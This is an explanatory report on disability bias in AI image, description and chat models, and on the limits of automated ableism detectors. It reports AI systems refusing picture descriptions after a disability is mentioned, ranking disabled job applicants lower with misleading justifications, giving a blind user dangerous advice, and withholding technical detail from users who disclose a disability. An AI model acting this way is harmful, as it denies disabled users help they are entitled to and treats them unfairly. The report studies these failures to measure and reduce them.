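Image generators depict disability narrowly. Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, made 119,680 pictures with 17 models, including Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini. Requests for a "disabled" person mostly produced pictures with wheelchairs in every model, and many pictures of blind people included blindfolds. Older white women appeared about 11 times as often in pictures of "disabled" people as in pictures with no stated impairment, and young white women about a third as often.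 Disability becomes more common with age, so an accurate set would also lean older. Another AI model judged the age, race and gender of the people shown, and no disabled people rated the pictures.

A mention of disability can also change how a model describes the same picture. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, tested this with 200 artificial but realistic pictures. Each model described every picture once without being told about any disability and nine more times after being told the person might have a particular kind of disability. In their example, the first description of a person at a desk mentions a "calm, professional workspace". In the description that follows a mention of mental health disorders, the same person seems "withdrawn and tense", and the lighting may reflect "emotional strain".

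Another AI model compared the descriptions and recorded how often the mention of disability led to each of these changes:

| Model | Unsupported interpretation | Stereotype | Full or partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Grok-4 | 36.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 0.0% | 41.7% |

Open stereotypes were rare, but three of these models often guessed at things the picture did not show. GPT-4o seldom did so, partly because it often declined to give a full description. A blind user would then learn less about a picture just because someone had mentioned a disability. The models were also asked to consider a condition that was not visible, which invited speculation. The same could happen when a user asks for a description of a friend and mentions that the friend has depression.

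Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) measured omission in *Who Gets Left Behind?* by asking 17 models 35 general questions, such as how workplaces can become more accessible, and counting how many of nine kinds of disability each answer covered. GPT-4.1 did best with 64%, or fewer than six of the nine, and the lowest score was 44%. Answers often covered vision, hearing and mobility, but most models mentioned speech impairments in fewer than a third of their answers. The researchers limited the length of the answers, so the models could not cover everything, but the models tended to leave out the same groups.

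None of these studies tested the most capable models of late 2026, which may do better.

### Why ordinary checks miss it

Most of the checks that disabled people use compare statements with facts. For Ally's illustration, a tool like GenAssist would check whether the picture shows disabled people and whether they look happy, and a party scene would pass. Some automatic checks even favour stereotypes. When Lichtenberg and colleagues used CLIPScore, a common measure of how well a picture matches a text, groups of pictures with wheelchairs or blindfolds scored highest, above groups that showed people studying or exercising. Someone who uses such a score to choose the best picture of a disabled person is therefore more likely to get one with a wheelchair.

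Comparing models doesn't help much either when they share a tendency. If three image generators all draw a wheelchair user, a blind person who compares descriptions of the pictures will find that they agree.

A human checker may share the assumption behind the framing. Glazko and colleagues warn that ableist errors tend to confirm people's biases, which makes them harder to catch. A sighted friend who hears the café description can look at the photograph and truthfully say it is right. If the friend also thinks a blind man needs courage to buy coffee, the word "brave" will not stand out.

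Omissions are hard to find because there is no text to check. An employer who asks GPT-4.1 how to make an office accessible could find every recommendation sound. To notice that the answer ignores people with speech impairments, the employer would have to think of that group independently or compare the answer with a list, such as the nine categories used by Dash and colleagues.

The problem is worse for someone who depends on the description. A sighted reader can look at the person at the desk and decide whether "withdrawn and tense" is fair, but a blind listener can't tell whether those words come from a frown in the picture or from the mention of a disorder. Asking "What in the picture shows that?" may expose a guess, as it did when Ethan challenged Be My AI about the guide dog, but the answer may also be made up. Mia could recognise the error about caregivers only because she already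 knew the paper.

Personal experience can help users notice ableist framing that a factual check would miss. Noah recognised the stereotype in "courageous" without needing to see anything. But people know their own disability best, so a blind reader might overlook a stereotype about deaf people.

### Rubrics written with the community

When facts can't settle whether a picture represents people well, someone has to decide what a good one looks like. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, worked on this in online workshops with ten blind and low-vision people in the UK, who discussed the guide cane, which a person holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles, and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading braille. Residents of Kerala and Tamil Nadu did the same for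 objects such as sarees and drums.

Participants considered AI-generated images and real photographs with the help of carefully written descriptions. They said whether each picture could represent the device to the general public, then named the features that mattered most. The researchers turned these answers into a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that an image had to meet in every case. A guide cane had to be a long stick with white sections and a tip at the bottom. The rubric ruled out curved handles, wooden walking sticks and candy-cane stripes. Participants wanted a cane that a blind person could use and that was hard to confuse with objects used mainly by sighted people.

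The researchers then applied the rubrics to 50 new images of each device from five models. 40% of the guide canes and 8% of the braille notetakers passed. When GPT-4o applied the notetaker rubric instead, it passed 20% of the notetakers. It was especially poor at judging whether the braille was valid, agreeing with the human answer 39% of the time.

Some criteria express a preference instead of correcting a mistake. Real notetakers have either a braille keyboard or an ordinary QWERTY one, so a factual check would accept pictures of either. Participants preferred pictures with braille keyboards, which emphasise tactile culture and fit their campaign for more public investment in accessible technology. GPT-4o's own rubric required the notetaker to have a "display for visual feedback", which a blind person cannot use.

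Blind people can use a rubric to set out what a good picture should show, but they still need another person or a model to apply it, so a rubric does not remove the shared access barrier.

### Whose standard to use

Disabled people disagree about wording. Some prefer person-first language, such as "person with a disability", because it puts the person before the condition. Others prefer identity-first language, such as "disabled person", often because they see disability as part of who they are or as something that society's barriers impose. Gadiraju and colleagues mostly use person-first language but acknowledge both preferences. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes work with a Kenyan organisation for "people of short stature" and an American one for "little people". Software that always replaced one term with the other would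 use the wrong term for some people.

Whether a description is ableist also depends on the speaker and the context. Some disabled activists call themselves "crips", but the word is still an insult when a stranger shouts it. A blind traveller can call their own journey courageous without implying that every blind traveller needs courage. Participants in the 2023 focus groups accepted realistic sad stories that did not make disability the cause of the tragedy.

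Context also affects whether to mention a disability. Panda and colleagues cite journalism guidelines that advise mentioning it only when it is relevant. But a blind person who asks what is happening in a group photograph may want to know that a colleague uses a wheelchair. Mentioning the wheelchair might give it too much weight, while leaving it out would withhold information that sighted people would see at once.

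People who share a disability or a culture do not always agree on images either. Across the three communities' rubric workshops, participants disagreed about 33% of the images. Blind and low-vision participants could not agree on whether a guide cane with red reflective tape was appropriate, so the researchers left the tape out of the rubric.

The main argument for a community standard is that a public image affects how people see the whole group. For the blind community in Kenya, it matters that images show blind people studying and working, because many people believe that educating blind people is pointless when their job prospects are poor. A general list of errors would not include this. The Community Scorers project therefore has an organisation collect 400 photographs that show how its members want others to see them. After consulting members, one designated person rates AI-generated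 images, and a separate model for each community learns from those ratings. A shared standard also spares individuals some of the work that Carla took on when she tried to explain to chatbots why blind people don't want pity, hoping future versions would learn from it.

Community standards are weak in one respect, because someone has to speak for the group. Ten volunteers cannot represent all blind people in the UK, and one person's ratings may not match those of other members. The Community Scorers project checked whether one community's rater was consistent over repeated ratings, but a consistent rater can still hold a minority view. Johnson and colleagues also acknowledge that leaving out contested criteria can favour dominant views.

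Individual preference works better when the output describes or speaks for one person. Kevin, another blind person Adnin and Das interviewed, edits ChatGPT's text when it describes someone's disability in a way that person would not like. Sam, the autistic character who had GPT-4 rewrite work messages, could reasonably keep the new wording even though colleagues found it robotic. Users can also tell a chatbot which terms they prefer. But they can correct only the framing they notice, and their preferences don't entitle them to decide how others are described.

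The standard should therefore depend on what the output is for. A chatbot that drafts a message about Kevin's own blindness should use the words he prefers. A publisher choosing a picture of blind students for a Kenyan textbook has better reason to follow the Kenyan organisation's standard than the taste of one blind employee.

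## Whether software can detect exclusionary framing

Whichever standard a publisher or user chooses, someone has to apply it to each text or picture. Software could help by pointing out exclusionary framing. Current tools can detect some subtle ableism in text, but they miss a lot of it and sometimes flag harmless remarks, including disabled people's descriptions of themselves.

### Word lists, toxicity classifiers and language models

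The simplest detector is a word list. A program searches the text for slurs and for terms such as "wheelchair-bound", and flags every match.

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how offensive or harmful a text is likely to be. Developers train it on large numbers of comments that people have rated, so it can detect insults that aren't on any list. Google built Perspective, a widely used classifier, to find comments that are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

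The third option is to ask a general-purpose language model whether a passage is ableist and why.

Tools for detecting ableist language work very differently from one another, as a sentence from a short story shows. For *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) had GPT-4o write about Emily, a blind woman making her morning coffee. In the story, "Emily felt a sense of accomplishment" as the smell filled the room. A third of participants called the sentence ableist because it praises her too much for an everyday task and implies low expectations of a blind person's life.

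A word list would not flag the sentence, since every word in it is harmless. Adding "accomplishment" to the list would catch it, but would also flag harmless uses of the word, such as in graduation speeches. A toxicity classifier would almost certainly give the sentence a low score, because it responds mainly to hostility and the sentence is warm.

A language model can connect details from different parts of a text, so if it had the whole story, it could link Emily's blindness to the praise for making coffee, explain the objection and suggest that she feel calm instead. It would have little basis for an objection if it saw only the sentence, because the word "blind" comes at the start of the story. A model told to find every ableist phrase will probably report some even if the text contains none.

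### Comparing software with disabled people's ratings

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, tested three classifiers and four language models on 200 comments, mostly from social media. The classifiers scored the comments for toxicity, and the language models scored them for toxicity and ableism. The researchers considered 175 of the comments ableist, of which 62 were openly hostile and 113 were subtler, such as patronising compliments and intrusive questions. They also asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate up to ten comments each.

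| Average score out of 10 | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of harmless comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Perspective | 3.34 | – | – |
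| Microsoft's Azure classifier | 3.39 | – | – |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 4.03 | – | – |

The classifiers gave ableist comments about half the toxicity score that disabled people did. Part of this gap may exist because the scales differ. A classifier's score usually reflects how likely readers are to object to a comment, while the participants rated how bad it was.

Studies that simply counted flags avoid this problem, and the software did worse in them. For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) collected 525 responses from three language models to prompts about disability. People with experience of disability judged whether each response was harmful. In one harmful response, a model told a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1% of the harmful responses, and a hate-speech classifier flagged 2%.

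*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) had six models write 2,820 conversations between hiring managers about a job candidate. Four toxicity and moderation tools flagged none of them, even though a manager in one conversation worried that parents "might be unsure about a blind teacher". A low toxicity score is therefore no evidence that a text treats disabled people with respect.

The language models came much closer to disabled people's ratings of the 200 comments. All four gave ableist comments far higher ableism scores than harmless ones, but they rated its severity differently. Claude's scores were higher than disabled people's, while Gemini's were lower and closer to those of non-disabled people. For the compliment "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see", disabled people gave a toxicity score of 8.4 and Gemini gave 2.6.

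Claude and Llama also overrated ableism in harmless comments. Their average scores were still low, so a detector that flags anything above 5 would probably pass most of these comments. But it would flag one explaining that a certain word is a slur and affects people with dwarfism. Disabled people rated that comment 1.3 for ableism, while Llama rated it 6.0 and Claude 6.6. A moderation system that relied on these scores could remove an objection to a slur. The study included only 25 harmless comments, some of which had nothing to do with disability, so it can't show how often this would happen.

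A further 40 disabled people assessed the models' explanations and found them clear about common kinds of ableism but often generic and judgmental. One comment was that blind people can't have light-sensitive migraines. Claude's explanation was that this showed a "fundamental misunderstanding of disability", which could apply to almost any ableist remark. A disabled participant explained that many blind people have some sight. The participant's explanation is more useful to someone deciding whether to accept a flag, because it gives a fact they can check.

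### Relying on keywords

In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) examined ableism towards autistic people. They had four small open models (Gemma-2 9B, Mistral 7B, Llama-3 8B and DeepSeek 7B) label 2,121 sentences as ableist or not, with the surrounding text for context. They compared the labels with those of human annotators, some of them autistic, and studied 100 of the models' explanations in detail.

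The models relied heavily on particular words. They often flagged "aspie" and "autie", informal words for an autistic person, even when autistic people used them to describe themselves. They almost always flagged sentences containing slurs, including ones that quoted a slur to reject it. But they tended not to flag sentences that called autism a "deficit" or an "illness", though the annotators considered those sentences ableist. Medical texts use such words very often, so the models may have learned to treat them as neutral.

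Rizvi and colleagues tried to correct this by giving the models labelled examples and by telling them to answer as someone who accepts autistic people. Neither method brought the models' labels much closer to the human ones. Even when given 58 examples of ableist "deficit" and "illness" language, the models still failed to flag similar sentences.

Some explanations were themselves ableist, such as when DeepSeek referred to people who aren't autistic as "normal". The models were also inconsistent. About 20% of the sentences in the detailed analysis got a different label or reason when the researchers ran them again. DeepSeek at first didn't flag a question about practising magic as an autistic person, then flagged it for suggesting that this could be difficult.

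The largest of these models has nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the leading systems have. The researchers also limited explanations to under five words, which left little room to discuss who is speaking or why. The results are a warning about small models in particular, which a company that screens millions of posts has a reason to use because they are cheaper to run.

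### When disabled people judge the AI's suggestions

Smith and colleagues got more favourable results with GPT-4o. They used it to write seven short stories, each about a person with a different kind of disability, including the one about Emily. Then 110 disabled people with training in diversity or disability issues marked ableist phrases in the story about their own group, explained each problem and suggested a correction.

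The annotators often disagreed. The seven groups scored between 0.18 and 0.40 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For each story, the researchers combined every phrase that at least two people had marked for similar reasons into one set of notes. GPT-4o drafted summaries of the explanations and corrections, and the researchers edited these to match the original comments.

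GPT-4o also made its own notes on the stories. About 106 other disabled people then assessed both sets, believing that AI had written both. They agreed with each set 72.3% of the time on average. Overall, 43.9% preferred the AI's notes, 23.4% preferred the human ones and 32.7% had no preference, but neither set was rated clearly higher when participants judged the explanations separately. They liked the AI's plain language and how its corrections matched its explanations. They valued the human notes for their emotional depth and grounding in experience, but found them wordy and sometimes inconsistent.

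The AI also overcorrected. In one story, it removed a mention of a character's Deafness, and a Deaf participant thought this made the portrayal worse. Some participants in the mental health group objected to softening language about suffering. One said that "diluting it is ableist" because it plays down what people go through.

### Why the results differ

These three studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other as much as they seem to.

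| | Text | What the models did | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phutane and colleagues | Social media comments | Scored each comment | Scores that people gave independently |
| Rizvi and colleagues | Sentences about autism | Labelled each as ableist or not | Labels from human annotators |
| Smith and colleagues | Stories chosen for their ableism | Marked, explained and rewrote phrases | Disabled people's opinions of the results |

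GPT-4o had the easiest task. Smith and colleagues kept a story only if at least two of three disabled testers found it ableist, so the model never had to recognise a harmless one. It could read the whole story, whereas the social media comments often didn't show who was speaking to whom. The judges rated only the sentences GPT-4o had flagged, so anything it missed didn't count against it.

Participants also read the AI's reasons before deciding whether they agreed. One autistic participant saw no ableism in a story at first but came to accept some of the AI's points. The explanation may have taught this person something true, or it may have been persuasive only because it was fluent. Agreeing with the AI after reading its explanation is therefore a weaker test of its output than reaching the same judgement independently.

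Newer models can do better at the harder task if they have precise definitions. For the study of hiring conversations, Phutane, Jung and colleagues defined eight kinds of harm with help from four experts who had experience of disability. These harms included infantilisation, which treats disabled people as less capable or independent, and tokenism, which values a candidate mainly for diversity. The researchers labelled conversations by hand and gave five models the same definitions.

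They scored the models with F1, which combines precision (P), the share of flags that are right, with recall (R), the share of real cases that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

They calculated this once for "harm present" and once for "harm absent" and averaged the results, so a perfect detector scores 1. On 100 conversations, GPT-5-chat scored between 0.75 and 0.97, depending on the kind of harm. It was best at detecting tokenism and worst at recognising when a manager worries about other people's prejudice. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason often lowered its scores.

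This shows that a capable model can apply a written standard fairly consistently, but other people may not share that standard. For example, the definitions count it as a harm when a manager says that, with the right tools, disabled candidates "can be just as productive as anyone else". Some disabled job applicants might welcome that remark.

GPT-5-chat then labelled the rest of the conversations. It found at least one harm in 99.7% of those about disabled candidates, but also in 43.3% of the 60 about a candidate with no stated disability, gender, nationality or caste. Most of the harm definitions refer to a disability or a marginalised identity, so at least some of the flags in those 60 conversations were probably false alarms.

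*SDARE-Bench* (2026), a more recent test, measures how well eight models do a related task, detecting stigma in conversations. DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly judged whether a two-person conversation contained stigma 88.6% of the time, but identified the stigma's source or type only 52% to 63% of the time. GLM-4.7 correctly judged whether stigma was present 62.2% of the time. None of these studies tested the most capable models of late 2026, which may do better.

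### False alarms when exclusionary passages are rare

Even a detector that does well in tests can produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose a publisher runs a detector on 1,000 AI outputs, of which 20 are exclusionary. If the detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it will flag 16 exclusionary outputs and 98 that are not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
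| Exclusionary | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not exclusionary | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flags (14%) are correct. An editor who checks them all will dismiss about six in seven, and may start dismissing the correct ones too.

In this example, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags far more than catching more cases does. If the detector caught all 20 exclusionary outputs but still wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, 17% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 80% but wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest, 62% would be correct.

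The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common exclusionary outputs are. In the *DisaBench* study, 13.9% of responses to everyday prompts were harmful. At that rate, about 56% of the original detector's flags would be correct. But Kim and colleagues wrote the prompts to probe for particular harms, so the rate across all user requests is probably lower. In Phutane and colleagues' set of comments, 87.5% were ableist, and at that rate about 98% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A high score on a test set like that is a poor guide to how many false alarms a publisher would get.

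### Bias that no single output shows

Suppose an AI system ranks a deaf job applicant second and explains that the other candidate has broader research experience. The explanation doesn't mention deafness, and a recruiter could find it reasonable. Software that checks only this explanation has nothing to flag. Any bias would show up only by comparing it with what the system would have said about the same applicant without the disability.

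Matched-pair testing looks for this difference by running the same input with and without a mention of disability. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) used it to test GPT-4. The researchers started with the CV of a disabled graduate student in computer science and left out anything that referred to disability. They then made six versions that each added a leadership award, a scholarship, a place on a panel and membership of a student organisation. These items referred to disability in general in one version and to a different specific condition in each of the other five.

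GPT-4 compared each enhanced CV with the plain one ten times for a real research job. The researchers repeated the test with a customised GPT-4 that they had told to avoid ableism and follow principles of disability justice.

| Times out of 10 that the enhanced CV came first | GPT-4 | Customised version |
|---|---|---|
| Disability in general | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
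| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Total out of 60 | 15 | 37 |

The enhanced CVs contained everything in the plain one plus four more achievements, so a fair system should have preferred them. GPT-4 preferred them only a quarter of the time. Its explanations look more suspicious when read together than separately. It wrote that the autistic candidate's CV put less emphasis on leadership, although that CV had an extra leadership award. It used the word "commendable" 30 times, always about an enhanced CV and usually before a criticism.

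Instructions helped, but unevenly. The customised version almost always preferred the CV that mentioned deafness but did no better than GPT-4 on the one that mentioned depression. An employer who checked only the deafness CV might think the instructions had solved the problem.

The test used one CV, one job and a model that is now old. The plain CV also lacked the four achievements, so the paired CVs differed in more than disability. GPT-4 might have penalized any extra awards, although the researchers found no penalty when they added awards unrelated to disability.

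In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) asked five small models to choose among three candidates with the same name, race, gender and qualifications. One candidate reported a disability, one reported having none and one declined to answer. Across 16 occupations and about 102,000 comparisons, every model most often chose the candidate who reported no disability. Mistral 7B explained one such choice by saying that the candidate had built a career "without needing accommodations", though nothing in the profile showed this.

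The models had to choose one candidate, so a slight preference could decide nearly every comparison. The results therefore show the direction of the bias more clearly than its size.

Matched pairs can reveal bias outside hiring too. Panda and colleagues had models describe the same picture with and without a mention of disability. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) reports that models give less technical information after a user discloses a disability. A blind engineer who asks how encryption works might get a correct, friendly answer that leaves out the mathematics. Only a comparison with the answer other users get would reveal the omission.

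### Who can run matched-pair tests

A matched-pair test needs many runs because models also change their decisions for trivial reasons. When Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues gave GPT-4 two identical CVs, it rated them equal in only seven out of ten comparisons. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found that even the models best at recognising strong candidates reversed a large share of their decisions when the same qualifications were worded differently. If changing one word moves an applicant from first to second place, the cause may be the word's meaning or merely that the text changed.

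A single comparison can also hide bias. A recruiter who ran GPT-4 once on a randomly chosen pair from the 2024 study would have had a 25% chance of seeing the disabled applicant ranked first. It takes roughly 30 runs to distinguish that rate from 50%.

A test can also hide differences between models if its clues are too obvious. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested whether nine models could infer applicants' social and cultural background from 620 CVs with identifying details removed. All nine could when the clues were obvious, and differences between them appeared only when the clues were faint. A test that states a disability in capital letters could similarly hide differences in how models treat a passing reference to a disability charity.

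Developers can run thousands of pairs before they release a model. An employer, or an outside auditor with access to the employer's screening system, can do the same with invented applicants. Academic researchers can test publicly available models but may not know what instructions a particular employer has added.

A rejected applicant usually can't do any of this, because they see only one decision and have no access to the screening system or the other applications. Someone using a chatbot at home could ask the same question ten times with a mention of their disability and ten times without it. They would need to start a new chat each time and turn off the chatbot's memory. If each answer takes half a minute to hear, a screen reader user would spend ten minutes listening, and would still have to judge whether one set was less detailed. A disability organisation could run this test once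 for all its members.

### Limits of automatic detection

A detector needs a standard, and disabled people disagree about what that should be. When pairs of annotators in the *DisaBench* study judged the same responses for pity, their agreement was 0.09, barely above chance. They agreed much more about physical danger and stereotypes. A detector that gives a plain yes or no on pity would present one side of a real disagreement as fact. It could instead report that some disabled readers object to a phrase and give their reason. For the sentence about Emily, reporting that "a third of readers objected" would tell the user more than labeling it "ableist".

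Omissions are also hard for software to detect, as when office accessibility advice leaves out people with speech impairments. A language model can check an answer against a list of groups the answer should cover, but someone has to write the list. Such a list would not catch the problem with the blind engineer's simplified answer, which leaves out mathematics rather than people.

The detector studies described here all used text. For pictures, a detector has to work from the image itself or from a description, which may leave out the fault. Suppose an image generator draws a blind man in a blindfold, as many of the generators that Lichtenberg and colleagues tested did. If the description says only "a blind man crossing a street", a text detector will not flag it. A text detector can also flag an ordinary photograph because its description is full of pity.

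A detector may also share the biases of the model whose output it checks, just as different models tend to make the same factual mistakes. The customised GPT-4 in the CV study had instructions to avoid ableism, yet it wrote that a focus on disability justice might mean a candidate was "less experienced in other areas of research". However, GPT-4o found ableist phrases in stories it had written, so a model can recognise faults when asked, even if it didn't avoid them when writing. But nobody counted the phrases it missed, and shared biases are most likely to show up in those.

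The most serious objection to a detector is that it can silence the people it is meant to protect. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish dataset for detecting stigma about stuttering, warns that existing tools may give neutral language about disability a worse score, which leads to false alarms on self-description, educational material and advocacy. A site using such a tool could remove an autistic person's post saying "I'm a proud aspie" but leave up a stranger's polite remark about their "deficits".

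Supporters of moderation can reply that leaving abuse online also silences people. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha cite research in which disabled people left online communities because of hate and harassment. This is a good argument for removing threats and direct abuse, which are easier to recognise. It is a much weaker argument for automatically removing anything that might be subtly ableist, because false alarms are more common in those cases and disabled people themselves disagree about them.

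*StutterStigma-TR* recommends using data about specific conditions and keeping the surrounding text, which should reduce these errors. But Rizvi and colleagues' models still relied on keywords when they had the surrounding text, so providing context doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

### Using flags to prompt human review

These objections are strongest when software makes the final decision. If a flag only prompts a person to look again, a false alarm takes some time but doesn't remove anyone's post. In the example with 1,000 outputs, an editor could read the 114 flagged outputs instead of all of them and still find 16 of the 20 exclusionary ones. A flagged output is seven times as likely to be exclusionary as a randomly selected one. The 98 false alarms made the detector look poor, but reading them is reasonable if the editor can skip the other 886 outputs.

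Participants in Smith and colleagues' study wanted this kind of tool. They asked for it to offer several possible corrections, acknowledge that views of ableism differ, and keep the writer's voice. The researchers recommend designing such tools as writing partners and avoiding fixed word lists, since a term that offends one group may be part of another's identity.

Review works only if the reviewer can recognise the problem. In the *DisaBench* study, disputes between annotators were settled by a fifth rater who had experience of testing AI for faults but not of disability. This rater flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the topic. Kim and colleagues decided not to release an automated judge with their test, because they think people with relevant experience should do the judging. An editor without that experience might dismiss the 16 correct flags along with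 the 98 false ones.

Paying disabled reviewers would help, and a detector could keep their workload manageable. It could also spare disabled employees from repeatedly explaining the same phrase to colleagues. The reviewers would still need to see a sample of unflagged outputs to find out what the detector misses. With only four exclusionary outputs among 886, they would have to read about 220 on average to find one.

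Blind and low-vision users can do some of this reviewing themselves. If a language model flags a sentence and gives a reason, a screen reader can read out both, and the user can decide whether they agree. A user with brain fog might be able to review one flagged sentence but not the whole document. For a picture, a blind user can judge the wording of the description but still needs a sighted person to say whether the man is wearing a blindfold.
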